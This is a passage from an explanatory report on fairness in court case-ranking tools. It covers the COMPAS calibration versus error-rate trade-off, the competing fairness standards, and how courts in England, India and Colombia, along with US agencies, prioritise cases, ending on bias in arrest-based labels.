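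If a calibrated score averages 0.60 for both Black and white recidivists, then with Broward's base rates it must average 0.42 for Black defendants with no new arrest and 0.26 for white ones. *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) explains that this result is almost obvious once one sees that a calibrated score's average in each group must equal that group's base rate.

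The proof does not depend on the scoring method. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the scorer doesn't see which group a person belongs to, and group membership adds no information beyond the person's other characteristics. The conflict arises anyway, so removing race from the inputs does not avoid it. They also point out that the result applies to human decision-makers. A court clerk who sorts cases by hand also has error rates and predictive values, even if nobody has measured them.

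#### What the proof leaves open

The theorem concerns average scores, and a calibrated score can have equal error rates at one threshold. Suppose a court has 100 family cases, 50 of them urgent, and 100 contract cases, 20 of them urgent. A tool sorts them as follows.

| | Family | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with the higher score | 50, of which 40 are urgent | 32, of which 16 are urgent |
| Higher score | 80% | 50% |
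| Cases with the lower score | 50, of which 10 are urgent | 68, of which 4 are urgent |
| Lower score | 20% | 6% |

The scores are calibrated for both kinds of case. If the court flags every case with a score of 50 percent or more, the false positive and false negative rates are all 20 percent. Chouldechova's equation still holds because the predictive values differ. Among flagged cases, 80 percent of family cases are urgent, but only 50 percent of contract cases are. The equal error rates also depend on the court treating all flagged cases alike. If it hears them in order of score, it hears every flagged family case before any flagged contract case, including the 16 flagged contract cases that are urgent.

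Another way to avoid the conflict is to weaken calibration. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) proposes a weaker criterion called Spanning, which is compatible with equal error rates even outside trivial cases. Every calibrated score meets Spanning, but a score can meet it without being calibrated, so a given score may still mean different things in different groups.

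### How much a tolerance helps

Courts don't need error rates to match exactly, but Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem. Scores can nearly meet all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. How much this limits courts in practice depends on how close to equal the base rates must be, or how close to perfect the prediction.

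In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) examined whether flags can have nearly equal error rates and predictive values across two groups. They searched for combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and positive predictive value that the groups could have at once while differing by no more than a set margin. With a margin of 5 percentage points, they found many such combinations when the groups' base rates were up to 10 points apart, and in some cases up to 20. They found the most when both base rates were near 50 percent.

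They then looked at five real datasets covering exams, loans, diabetes and census questions. For each of 32 pairings of an outcome with a characteristic such as sex or race, they checked whether any list of people met all three standards within a small margin. In 29 of the 32, a list of at least one length did. One of the three failures was a German exam in Ukraine, where the outcome occurred for 27 percent of rural students and 9 percent of urban ones. A census question about travel time had a slightly larger gap between racial groups, but its base rates were closer to 50 percent, and lists of any length from 5 to 55 percent of the people could meet all three standards.

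These results are less encouraging than they look because the search program used data on who had the outcome to choose the lists. The search showed that a suitable list existed, but not that anyone could have found it with the information available beforehand. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that finding such a model is a separate problem.

Broward County illustrates the difference. At its base rates, the following combination is arithmetically possible, and every gap is within 5 points.

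| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 26% | 22% |
| False negative rate | 55% | 50% |
| Positive predictive value | 65% | 60% |

The figures for white defendants are close to what COMPAS achieved, but those for Black defendants are worse than it could achieve. In the sample from Flores and colleagues, the county could have flagged every Black defendant with a high score and a random two-fifths of those with a medium score. Its false positive rate would have been the same 26 percent, but it would have missed only about 48 percent of recidivists. Bringing all three gaps within the tolerance would mean making COMPAS less accurate for Black defendants.

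Bell and colleagues also argue that having few places to allocate makes it easier to meet all three standards, because a shorter list from a well-calibrated score has a higher predictive value. But a short list also makes the false negative rates nearly equal, simply because most urgent cases in both groups go unflagged. Suppose a court has 300 urgent cases, half from each of two groups, and can flag 7 for early hearings. If all 7 flags go to urgent cases in one group, the false negative rates are about 95 and 100 percent. The difference passes a 5-point test even though the other group gets no early hearings.

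### An exact account of the trade-off

How much unfairness remains when a score satisfies neither standard fully? Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, derived an equation for it. They assume that the score is calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily within each group, and they define two quantities:

- Miscalibration is the difference between the groups' outcome rates among people with the same score.
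- Imbalance is the difference between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome.

Each is a weighted sum over all scores or outcomes, with more weight where there are many people and both groups are well represented. For a yes-or-no outcome, the identity is:

miscalibration + imbalance = mean squared error × difference in group share

The mean squared error is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, which counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. The difference in group share is one group's share of the people with the outcome minus its share of the people without it. Elzayn and Goldin call the product the "total unfairness budget".

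The proof uses covariance, a measure of how much two quantities rise and fall together. Let C be the covariance between the outcome and membership in the group. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it, this time for both groups combined.

1. Split C by score. The part that remains among people with the same score is the miscalibration. The rest is the covariance between score and group, because with a calibrated score the average outcome at each score is the score itself.
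2. Split the covariance between score and group by outcome. The part that remains among people with the same outcome is the imbalance. The rest is C × (y − x), because the average score rises from x to y between the two outcomes.
3. So C = miscalibration + imbalance + C × (y − x), which means that miscalibration + imbalance = C × (1 − (y − x)).
4. C equals the variance of the outcome times the difference in group share, and 1 − (y − x) equals the mean squared error divided by the same variance. The variance cancels, leaving the identity.

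The impossibility theorem follows. If miscalibration and imbalance are both zero at every point, the right side is zero, so either the score makes no errors or the base rates are equal.

Each label in ProPublica's table can be treated as a score equal to the overall rate of new arrests among people with that label, which is 62 percent for flagged defendants and 32 percent for the others. The mean squared error is then 0.226. Black defendants made up 66 percent of those with a new arrest and 55 percent of those without one, a difference of 0.116. Imbalance (0.0147) and miscalibration (0.0116) add up to 0.0263. Miscalibration is therefore about 44 percent of the total, even though Northpointe claimed success on calibration. Most of it comes from the racial gap in new arrests among people with low scores.

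With a fixed population, total unfairness falls only if the predictions become more accurate. A change that leaves the squared error the same can only shift unfairness from one kind to the other. Elzayn and Goldin tried several standard fairness methods on the COMPAS data and three other datasets, and found that methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase the other. They also tended to make the predictions less accurate, which increased the total.

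At COMPAS's level of accuracy, buying a better predictor would help a court only a little, and the court would still have to choose between equal error rates and equal predictive values. A useless score that gave every defendant the overall rate of 47 percent would have a total of 0.0289, and the COMPAS labels reduced that total by only 9 percent.

The identity also has a weakness as a test of fairness, because differences in opposite directions cancel out. A tool that favors one group at high scores and the other at low scores could have a total near zero. Elzayn and Goldin note that the identity describes what is possible but doesn't determine which kind of unfairness is worse.

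### Graded outcomes

The argument so far assumes a yes-or-no outcome, such as a new arrest. Case severity is a matter of degree, and Elzayn and Goldin show that the conflict can disappear when outcomes are graded.

Their example also works for severity. Suppose that severity is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that a tool can detect only whether a case is above 50. It scores every case below 50 as 25 and every case above 50 as 75, the average severity of each half. Tenants bring 90 percent of the cases above 50 and landlords bring 90 percent of those below, but within each half, both groups' cases are spread evenly. A score of 75 then means an average severity of 75 for both groups, and a case with a true severity of 80 scores 75 whoever brings it. The tool satisfies both standards, although it is imprecise and tenants' cases are more severe on average.

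The example depends on a sudden jump, since cases with severities of 49 and 51 score 25 and 75. Elzayn and Goldin prove that the impossibility returns if a group's share of cases rises or falls steadily with severity and the average score never changes by more than the severity does. The second condition is common in practice, because prediction methods tend to pull estimates toward the average.

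The conflict also returns if the court converts severity into a yes-or-no category. Suppose it decides that cases above 75 are urgent and the rest are not. Among the non-urgent cases, the average score is now 66 for tenants' cases and 28 for landlords' cases, although nobody has changed the tool. A vendor's claim that graded scores avoid the impossibility theorem therefore holds only if the court uses the scores themselves instead of sorting cases into urgent and routine.

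Fairness rules can also conflict when benefits are measured by degree. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) examines how to divide scarce resources when people gain different amounts from them. It proves that rules meant to make the allocation equally effective for every group can be incompatible, depending on what each rule compares the gains with.

### Which standard should give way

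One response to the conflict is to test a tool against more criteria. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that no finite list can certify fairness, because some further criterion will fail whenever the two groups' data differ at all. If fairness required meeting every criterion, almost nothing would be fair, which is a reason to doubt that every failed criterion is an injustice. They also point out that researchers studying educational and employment tests found similar incompatibilities in the 1960s and 1970s. Since 2016, the argument has mostly been about which criteria a tool should meet.

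#### The same threshold for everyone

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that unequal error rates are a poor sign of unfairness. In their view, a fair system holds everyone to the same threshold, so it starts flagging Black and white defendants at the same level of risk. Error rates also depend on people far from the threshold. A group with many borderline cases will have more errors than a group with many clear ones, even if the threshold is the same and every risk estimate is correct.

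The philosopher Brian Hedden isolated this effect in a thought experiment. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), he imagines 40 people who each receive a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and who then go at random into one of two rooms. The algorithm reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50 percent. If the coins land as often as their labels imply, the results are:

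| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Base rate of heads | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

The base rates are equal, nobody could make better predictions, and the algorithm ignores the rooms completely, yet the error rates differ. Hedden concludes that equal error rates are not necessary for fairness. The predictive values differ too, which is less often noticed, so Northpointe's own standard of predictive parity is not necessary either. Of the eleven criteria he considers, the example rules out all but calibration within groups as necessary for fairness.

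Hedden does not claim that race is like a room. Rooms have no history of oppression and do not influence how a coin lands. *People Are Not Coins*, a reply to Hedden summarized by its authors for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, argues that his reasoning does not apply to most automated decision systems in use, and that the criteria he rejects may even be necessary for some of the most common ones.

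For a court, the main difference is that a case file, unlike a coin's label, doesn't contain everything anyone could know about the case. Suppose that Room A holds cases with lawyers and detailed filings, while Room B holds cases that people brought themselves on a one-page form. The tool gives Room B's cases middling scores because the forms contain little information, and it misses 40 percent of the urgent ones, compared with 10 percent in Room A. Its scores may still be perfectly calibrated. But the court could telephone the people in Room B or add three questions to the form, and if it chooses not to, it is partly responsible for the higher error rate.

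Calibration has problems too. Everyone belongs to many groups, so a score calibrated by race may still mean different things for men and women, or for Black women and white women. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every possible group. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, adds that people do not usually regard a lack of calibration as unfair bias in ordinary settings such as hiring, and he sees no clear reason to judge algorithms differently.

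#### Belief and action

Deborah Hellman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, gives more weight to errors. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), she argues that predictive parity concerns what to believe about a person with a given score, while error rates bear on how to treat people, and fairness is usually about treatment. She therefore prefers to compare groups by their ratio of false positive to false negative rates. In Broward County this ratio was 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants, so errors tended to count against Black defendants and in favor of white ones.

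Belief and action are harder to separate than this suggests, because judges act on what they believe. If COMPAS's error rates matched but flagged defendants had a 70 percent risk in one group and 59 percent in the other, a judge who treated all flagged defendants alike would hold the two groups to different standards of risk. The ratio can also mislead. In Hedden's example, it is 3 in Room A and 1 in Room B even though nobody has done anything unfair.

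Hellman claims only that unequal ratios are a reason to suspect unfairness, for example because the data are biased or the tool compounds an earlier injustice. Hedden accepts that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness, so their positions are closer than they first appear. A court that finds unequal error rates should look for the cause before it adjusts any scores. If the cause is biased records or files with too little information, the court can try to fix them. If the cause is that one group has more borderline cases, equalizing the error rates would mean treating equally urgent cases differently.

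#### Fairness of the whole system

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that the debate should be about the whole system that makes a decision, including the institution, its staff and the people it affects. He thinks fairness belongs to that system, and that one algorithm's statistics are little help in judging it. Even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity, he argues, it would still be an open question whether the state may lock people up for crimes they have not committed, and whether defendants could understand and challenge their scores. He treats measures such as error rates as diagnostics that may reveal a discriminatory system, and says designers should never use them as constraints.

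This is a good reason not to accept a passed bias test as proof that a court treats people fairly, but it does not remove the conflict. Chouldechova's equation applies to a court's final list of early hearings as much as to the software's output, because that list is also a set of flags, whoever drew it up. If urgent cases are more common in one group than another, the whole system will also have unequal error rates or unequal predictive values, unless it makes no mistakes of one kind.

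The wider view adds more remedies to choose from. Narayanan argues that budgets rarely fix the number of places, since collecting data and building a model also cost money. Most discussions of scarce resources nonetheless take that number as given and ask who should get the places. He cites research showing that, under certain conditions, expanding access does more good than predicting need more accurately. A court about to pay for a more accurate ranking could compare its cost with that of two extra urgent hearings a week, which would not take a place from either group.

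## How court software ranks cases

Getting from a case file to a hearing date usually takes five steps. Someone enters details of the case, such as the charge, the filing date or whether the defendant is in custody. The court or its software turns those details into *features*, the facts that count toward the ranking. It then combines the features into a score or a tier, sorts the cases, and fits them into a calendar with a limited number of judges, courtrooms and working days. The fairness measures in the earlier sections test the score or the flag, but the hearing date is what affects the people in a case, and a lower-scoring case can be scheduled first.

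Courts differ in how many of these steps they give to software. In the examples below, programs that compute an order from a score, or that also set the dates, exist only in research papers. Courts in England and Colombia let people decide the order and use software for narrower jobs, such as estimating how long a case will take or finding cases on a given topic.

### Tiers set by a judge

Criminal courts in England and Wales rank cases by written rules, without a score. Their National Listing Framework came into force on October 1, 2026 (*listing* is the English term for giving a case a court date). The rules are in the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Practice Direction on Listing in the Criminal Courts* (2026), which has the force of law and replaces local listing practices. According to the Judiciary of England and Wales' *A new approach to criminal listing* (2026), courts sometimes handled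 similar cases differently only because their customs differed, and words such as "floater" and "backer" had come to mean different things in different courts.

Under the new rules, a case's priority depends on "the human impact of delay", meaning the effect of delay on the participants and on the fairness of the proceedings. This is a test of urgency, in which severity is one factor among several. The judge must consider the seriousness of the offense, whether a defendant is in custody, whether anyone involved is a child or otherwise vulnerable, and how delay would affect the evidence and people's safety, wellbeing or recovery. The availability of judges, courtrooms and lawyers is secondary.

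In the Crown Court, which tries the more serious criminal cases, the judge puts each case into one of seven priority tiers.

| Tier | Cases | Usual type of date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any case involving a death, or one where someone is so vulnerable that delay is likely to have an exceptional impact | Fixed |
| 2 | Any case with at least one of these: evidence that depends on the memory of lay witnesses; a serious risk that delay will harm the evidence; a likely material effect of delay on someone's ability to take part; a witness likely to travel from abroad; significant disputed expert evidence; a trial estimate of more than five days | Fixed |
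| 3 | Other cases that need lay witnesses | Flexible |
| 4 | Cases that rest wholly or mainly on police, investigator or documentary evidence, or that otherwise suit shorter trial management | Flexible |
| 5 | Cases for a High Court judge | Fixed |
| 6 | Cases on the Terrorism Cases List | Fixed |
| 7 | Cases on the Economic Crime List | Fixed |

Tiers 5 to 7 are specialist lists that override everything else, so the numbers do not form a scale from 1 to 7. A terrorism case involving a death, for example, is in Tier 6. If no specialist list applies, a case that fits more than one tier goes into the highest.

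Some of the criteria have little to do with urgency. A case involving a death is in Tier 1 even if nobody would suffer from a later trial. A trial expected to last six days or involve a dispute between experts is harder to schedule, but that does not by itself mean that waiting will hurt anyone. But the rules do prevent several obvious shortcuts. Custody alone does not determine the tier. Sexual offense cases ordinarily go into Tier 2, and a judge may not move one up to Tier 1 solely because of the type of offense or the victim's trauma. A sexual offense case with mostly digital evidence may belong in Tier 3 or 4.

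#### How a judge assigns the tier

The judge chooses the tier at the plea and trial preparation hearing, the first substantive hearing in the Crown Court. The police or prosecutor should already have sent a summary of the case, and both sides must supply the information the judge needs. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Guidance for Practitioners* (2026) advises lawyers to be specific. A lawyer who argues that delay would harm a witness should explain why, since a label such as "vulnerable" gives the judge little information. Supplying these details is equivalent to data entry in a software system and has the same weakness, because a judge cannot give weight to a difficulty that nobody has mentioned.

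The boundary between Tiers 2 and 3 seems hardest to apply consistently. A case belongs in Tier 2 if its evidence "depends on the recollection of lay witnesses" and in Tier 3 if it merely requires lay witness evidence, but most lay witnesses testify from memory. The Practice Direction reserves Tier 3 for cases where delay would affect the witnesses or the proceedings less. Yet the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Judicial Guidance on Listing Decisions at the Plea and Trial Preparation Hearing* (2026) tells judges that any one Tier 2 criterion is enough, and that they should not replace the criteria with a general test of harm from delay. Two careful judges could put the same assault case in different tiers, and one would ordinarily give it a fixed date while the other gave it a flexible one.

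In its *National Listing Framework (Guidance No. 3)*, the Judiciary of England and Wales asks presiding judges, who supervise listing across a region, to look out for recurring differences in how court centers use the tiers. Comparing court centers would not reveal whether judges in one court treat two groups of defendants or witnesses differently.

#### From tier to date

A fixed date is a specific day on which the court is highly confident of having a judge and courtroom. With a flexible date, the trial should start within a day or two of a target day in some courts, and may start at any time in a period of up to a week in others. Judges can depart from the usual type of date in the interests of justice, for example when a flexible date would let the trial start much sooner.

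A case's tier guides its date but does not determine it. A Tier 1 case does not automatically displace a Tier 3 case that already has a date. If one has to move, the judge must compare how delay would affect each. The rules also do not rank cases within a tier. Two Tier 2 trials may get dates months apart because one needs a rare expert or a larger courtroom.

In the weeks before a trial, staff check whether the plan still works. The court publishes an advance list four weeks ahead. In the following week, listing staff meet prosecutors and the unit that looks after witnesses to review which trials are ready. The court then publishes a firm list two weeks before the trial and a daily list the day before.

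#### How a tier can change

The parties must tell the court about any new fact that might affect a case's tier, such as a witness's illness or a change in custody, and the judge can then revise the tier. If a trial slips past the date the judge had in mind at the first hearing, the extra wait is another reason for priority. When a court runs out of time for a trial, a judge must reconsider its priority before staff rebook it. A trial that has missed its flexible period should get a fixed date where practicable.

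None of this is automated. The Judiciary of England and Wales says that the framework does not reduce judges' decisions to "an administrative or automated process". The framework could still make automation easier later, because the Practice Direction lets the Senior Presiding Judge require listing information as structured data. After a few years of recording tiers, reasons and trial dates in a standard format, someone might want to train a model on them, but the model would learn what judges had decided, including any inconsistency between them.

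The framework is in use but still new. Cases that were already pending on October 1 get a tier only when they next come before a judge. There are 77 Crown Court centers, according to the Judiciary of England and Wales' *New Practice Direction on Listing will support criminal courts to prioritise cases*, and each must publish a local plan within nine months of the start date. None of these official documents gives error rates by group. To measure them, someone would have to review a sample of cases and decide which tier each should have had. The rates still need to be measured even though the framework doesn't use software, because Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem applies to human rankings too.

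### Predictions that inform listing

A court can also leave the decision to a person and use software to supply one piece of information. The UK Parliament's *Court Modernisation* (2026), a written statement by the Ministry of Justice on February 24, announced pilots of such a tool in Preston and Isleworth Crown Courts. The ministry was developing it to give listing officers, who organize the court calendar, fuller information about how long cases are likely to take.

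The tool therefore predicts duration, not severity or urgency. "How long" could mean the number of days a trial will occupy a courtroom or the number of months until the case ends. The first seems more likely because it is more useful for filling a calendar. The ministry did not report the tool's inputs, its accuracy, or its error rates by group.

A prediction of duration can still change which case is heard first. Suppose a courtroom is free from Wednesday to Friday and two trials are waiting. If the tool predicts three days for one and five for the other, the listing officer has a good reason to choose the shorter trial, even if the longer one is more urgent. If the estimate is too low, the trial overruns and the next one has no courtroom.

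Duration also affects priority directly under the National Listing Framework, where a trial estimate of more than five days is enough to put a case in Tier 2. The lawyers supply that estimate and the judge is supposed to test it. If judges began to rely on a predicted duration instead, a change from five days to six could move a case from Tier 4 to Tier 2. None of the official documents describes such a link between the pilots and the tiers, but the example shows how a tool built for one purpose could influence another decision.

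A second tool is still being planned. According to Legal Futures' *AI legal assistants to help speed up work of Crown Court*, the ministry said judges were already planning to use AI to identify cases that are ready for trial and to group similar hearings. The tool would assess readiness, which is again different from urgency. But courts must not list a case for trial unless it is ready or they expect it to be ready by the trial date. If the tool wrongly treated an urgent case as unready, the case might not be listed even if it was in a high tier.

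Courts currently rely on lawyers' certificates and the pre-trial staff meeting to check whether cases are ready. Legal Futures does not explain how the new tool would check this, and it reports no test results. The chief executive of the Law Society, which represents solicitors, asked the government to thoroughly evaluate AI in the Crown Court and publish the findings.

### Weighted scores and text rankers

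The tools closest to COMPAS calculate a number for each case and sort by it. The simplest method is a weighted sum, like the one behind a COMPAS raw score. *CaseLinker* (2026) is a rare example with published weights, although it ranks reports of online crimes against children for police analysts, not cases for courts. Signs of severity have a weight of 35 percent, the number of victims 30 percent, the type of case 25 percent and violent language 15 percent. The volume of evidence and whether a suspect is a registered offender have weights of 10 percent each.

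These weights add up to 125 percent rather than 100, but this does not affect the ranking. The program rescales the sums so that the lowest case in the batch gets 5 and the highest gets 10, and dividing every weight by 1.25 would leave the final scores unchanged. The rescaling does, however, make each case's score depend on the other cases in its batch. If the sums in a batch run from 20 to 100, a case with 60 gets a score of 7.5. If a new case arrives with a sum of 120, the same case drops to 7, and anyone using a fixed threshold of 7.5 would stop treating it as a priority. Scores from two offices are also not comparable, because a score of 10 means only that a case is the highest in its batch.

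#### An Indian scheduling framework

*A Comprehensive Framework for Efficient Court Case Management and Prioritization* (Varma, Warior and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed for India, where about 52 million cases are pending. The system covers every step from intake to hearing date.

1. A lawyer or court registrar enters the case, including its filing date, the relevant sections of law, its severity, and a priority level of Urgent, Medium or Ordinary.
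2. The program sorts cases into criminal, family and civil, and works out each case's age from its filing date and earlier hearings.
3. A regression model, which estimates a number from several inputs, turns the age, severity, priority level and sections of law into a weight. Lawyers and judges advised on how much the sections of criminal law should count.
4. The program sorts the cases by weight.
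5. It fills each working day with up to 100 cases, 50 of them new and 50 with earlier hearings, and notifies the people involved by text message or email.

If a case has waited longer than a set limit, the program multiplies its weight by a fixed number to move it up. Judges can also specify when the next hearing should be.

Varma and colleagues do not give the regression formula, its coefficients, the waiting limit or the multiplier. They do give the final weights for five invented cases, here in order of weight:

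| Case | Filed | Severity | Priority entered | Earlier hearings | Weight | Hearing date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | Jan 1, 2024 | High | Urgent | 4 | 0.95 | July 15, 2025 |
| Cheating | Feb 1, 2024 | High | Urgent | 5 | 0.90 | July 20, 2025 |
| Divorce | June 1, 2024 | Medium | Medium | 3 | 0.70 | Aug 1, 2025 |
| Causing hurt | Apr 1, 2025 | Medium | Ordinary | 2 | 0.50 | Sept 15, 2025 |
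| Breach of contract | Feb 1, 2025 | Low | Ordinary | 0 | 0.45 | Aug 30, 2025 |

In the last two rows, the assault case has a higher weight than the contract case but gets a date 16 days later. Varma and colleagues don't comment on this, but the daily quotas may explain it. The contract case has had no hearings, so it competes for the 50 places for new cases, while the assault case competes with the older ones. If the queue of older cases is longer, a case with a higher weight can get a later date. Anyone checking this system for fairness would therefore need to test the dates as well as the weights.

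The table also does not show how much the model contributes. The weights follow the priority level that a person typed in, with both Urgent cases at the top, the Medium case next and the two Ordinary cases at the bottom. A lawyer who wants an early hearing has a reason to choose Urgent, and the design does not include a check on that choice.

The multiplier adds least to the weights of low-weight cases, which it is meant to protect. Suppose it is 1.5 and both the divorce and the contract case are overdue. Their weights rise to 1.05 and about 0.68, so the gap between them grows from 0.25 to 0.375. Adding the same amount to both weights would have kept the gap at 0.25.

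In simulated tests, the model had a precision (positive predictive value) of 99.8 percent and a recall of 99.4 percent. Recall is the share of true cases that a tool finds, so the false negative rate was 0.6 percent. These figures are hard to interpret because the model produces weights from 0 to 1, which count as positive or negative only once someone sets a threshold, and Varma and colleagues do not state one. All 10,000 cases were also invented, so the result cannot show that the ranking would match a judge's view of real cases.

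The framework is a research prototype, with a pilot planned in a regional court. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that it might favor criminal cases over civil and family ones, and propose regular audits and expert review of the weights. They report no error rates by case type or by group of people.

#### A ranker that reads text

Some researchers have tried to rank cases from the documents themselves. In *LLMPR* (short for Large Language Model-based Petition Ranking), Gayen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) used 7,593 documents from the Supreme Court of India and report accuracy above 99 percent. That figure does not mean that their tool can recognize an urgent petition.

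The documents came with labels showing whether the court had accepted or rejected each petition, but none for urgency, so the researchers based an urgency score on how soon the court held a first proceeding after accepting the petition. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to extract the two dates from each document and count the days between them. The score to predict was 1 ÷ days², so a petition heard after 10 days scores 0.01, and one heard after 100 days scores 0.0001.

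The researchers then gave their models the number of days as an input. The score was calculated from that number, so the models needed to learn only the formula. Using just the days and a few other numbers, such as the word count, one model achieved a Spearman correlation of 0.998. This measure compares two orderings and is 1 when they are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. But a court ranking a new petition doesn't know how many days it will wait, because the ranking is supposed to decide that.

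The accuracy figure has a separate problem. Gayen and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it was within a set distance of the true score. Because of the formula, nearly every true score is close to zero, so a model can pass by predicting something close to zero for everyone. With one way of encoding the text, a model called a random forest had a Spearman correlation of 0.991 and a simpler one called ElasticNet had −0.338, which means that it tended to put the petitions in the wrong order. Both had an accuracy of 99.629 percent. (That percentage matches a test on 539 petitions with two misses.)

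In the researchers' best result, 67 percent of predictions were within 10 percent of the true score. That figure may rest on very few petitions, because all seven percentages they report for this test are multiples of one-twelfth.

Gayen and colleagues conclude that text adds little and that the signs of urgency are mostly in features such as dates and length, but their experiment can't support that. The documents averaged more than 20,000 words, and most of the language models processed only the first 128 tokens (words or pieces of words). The documents also appear to be judgments, not petitions. Several of the printed samples open with a judge's name followed by "Leave granted", which a court writes after it has taken up a case. A tool trained on them would learn from information that does not exist when a petition arrives.

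LLMPR is a research prototype, and its developers give no results by group. They acknowledge that it works only in English and does not explain its rankings.

### Selecting cases for attention

Some courts have to choose which cases to consider at all. In Colombia, anyone can ask a judge to protect a fundamental right through an action called a *tutela*, and judges must send every tutela decision to the Constitutional Court for possible review. Saavedra and Upegui (2021) report in *PretorIA and automating the processing of human rights cases* that the court received 620,242 in 2019. It issued 404 rulings from this process that year, or about one for every 1,500 files. Law students summarize the files, and two justices, drawn at random each month, select the cases. Their criteria include the urgency of protecting a right, but also whether a case raises a new legal question or would settle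 a conflict between earlier rulings, so the most urgent case is not always the one they should choose.

#### Prometea

Between November 2018 and January 2019, the court tested Prometea, a system from the public prosecutor's office in Buenos Aires, on cases about the right to health. Its developers reported that it processed 2,016 decisions and flagged 32 of them, or 1.6 percent, as the most urgent.

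The Universidad de los Andes' *Herramientas digitales al servicio de la justicia en Colombia* records a public discussion of the trial of a system that used machine learning to pick out cases for priority treatment. Staff could look through the cases the system had passed over. The public did not know which criteria it had applied, and speakers cited COMPAS as a warning about discrimination. The organizers recommended checking whether the system chose the same cases people would have chosen without it. That would have been a useful test, though a match would show only that the system selected cases as people already did.

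#### PretorIA

The court did not adopt Prometea's predictive function. Instead, it worked with the same Argentine team to develop PretorIA, which labels decisions but does not suggest which cases are urgent. Staff define categories that matter for selection and write rules to detect them using keywords, sentence patterns or both. The program applies these rules to each decision and attaches the labels. Users can search by label or word, list the labels on a decision, and compile statistics. In the version that Saavedra and Upegui examined in late 2020, the classification used no machine learning.

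The difference affects how people can check the system. When PretorIA misses a label, staff can find the rule that failed and rewrite it, but if Prometea missed an urgent case, the cause might lie in patterns that no person had written down. The court's technical team planned to keep labeling batches of decisions by hand and comparing their labels with PretorIA's.

PretorIA can still influence which cases get attention. A decision with unusual wording or a poor scan may not match any rule, so someone who searches by label would not see it. Saavedra and Upegui consider the risk to individual rights low, because the program sorts texts and not people, and because nobody has a right to have the Constitutional Court review their case. That distinction from COMPAS is fair, but they also note that a person's age, sex or ethnic group can be relevant to selection, so a rule that detects one group's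 circumstances less reliably could put that group at a disadvantage.

By March 2026, PretorIA was in use. Blavatnik School of Government's *Colombia* (2026) describes it as a trained search engine that processes about 4,500 cases a day, while people still review each case and make the selection by hand. The school's researchers also say that the court uses Prometea, and that it is 96 percent accurate and cut selection time from 96 days to two minutes. But Saavedra and Upegui interviewed the court's technical team and found that publicity had repeatedly presented Prometea's short trial as a working system. The two-minute figure also appears in the developers' publicity for that trial, so the claim about current use probably comes from the same confusion. Neither account gives error rates by group for Prometea or PretorIA.

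#### Quick Disability Determination

The US Social Security Administration, which is a government agency and not a court, does use predictions to select cases. In its Quick Disability Determination process, a computer model routinely screens new applications for disability benefits to find claims that are very likely to succeed and that staff should be able to verify quickly. State agencies then decide those claims on a faster track. This gets money to some severely ill people sooner, but the model selects for easy approval and not for need. Someone who is about to lose their home, and whose medical records are scattered among several clinics, may need a quick decision more but be less likely to get one.

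## What the score is trained to predict

Northpointe designed COMPAS's recidivism scale to predict new offenses, but both sides tested it against new arrests because nobody keeps a complete list of offenses. Arrest data count people who reoffend without getting caught as non-reoffenders, and people arrested by mistake as reoffenders. If the police are more likely to arrest offenders from one group, that group's base rate in the data will be higher than other groups' even if its members offend no more often.

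### What arrest records hide

Suppose a court releases 100 defendants from each of two neighborhoods, the north side and the south side, and 40 from each commit a crime within two years. The police patrol the north side heavily and arrest 30 of its 40 offenders, but they arrest only 20 of the 40 on the south side. The recorded base rates are 30 and 20 percent, although the true rate is 40 percent in both.

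A score that gives every northerner a 30 percent risk and every southerner a 20 percent risk is perfectly calibrated against this record, but it wrongly rates northerners as riskier when the two groups are equally risky. Error-rate balance doesn't reveal such errors either. A tool that flags exactly the 50 people whom the police will arrest has false positive and false negative rates of zero in both groups, so it passes every test in the COMPAS dispute. Yet it misses 25 percent of northern offenders (10 of 40) and 50 percent of southern offenders (20 of 40).

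More arrest records would not expose the problem, because they would look identical if only 30 northerners and 20 southerners had offended and the police had caught them all. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) uses the term "target variable bias" for a gap between reoffending and rearrest that differs by race. Racial differences in rearrest can come from different involvement in crime or from different policing, and we cannot separate the two using rearrest figures alone.

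In the corrected Broward County data, 43 percent of Black defendants and 30 percent of white defendants had a new arrest. If equal shares of both groups reoffended and unequal policing explains the whole difference in base rates, the police must have caught Black reoffenders about 1.4 times as often as white ones. The data are not enough to tell whether they did.

Surveys can reveal offenses that didn't lead to an arrest. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) uses two national surveys, one about drug use and one about crimes people have suffered, to estimate how often an offense leads to an arrest in each group. Dividing a group's arrests by that rate gives an estimate of its offenses. If one group's offenses lead to arrest one time in five and another's one time in ten, two arrests correspond to about 10 offenses in the first group and 20 in the second.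 A test that compares people with equal arrest records would then compare people who behave quite differently, and could make a biased tool look fair.

#### Whether some arrests are better evidence

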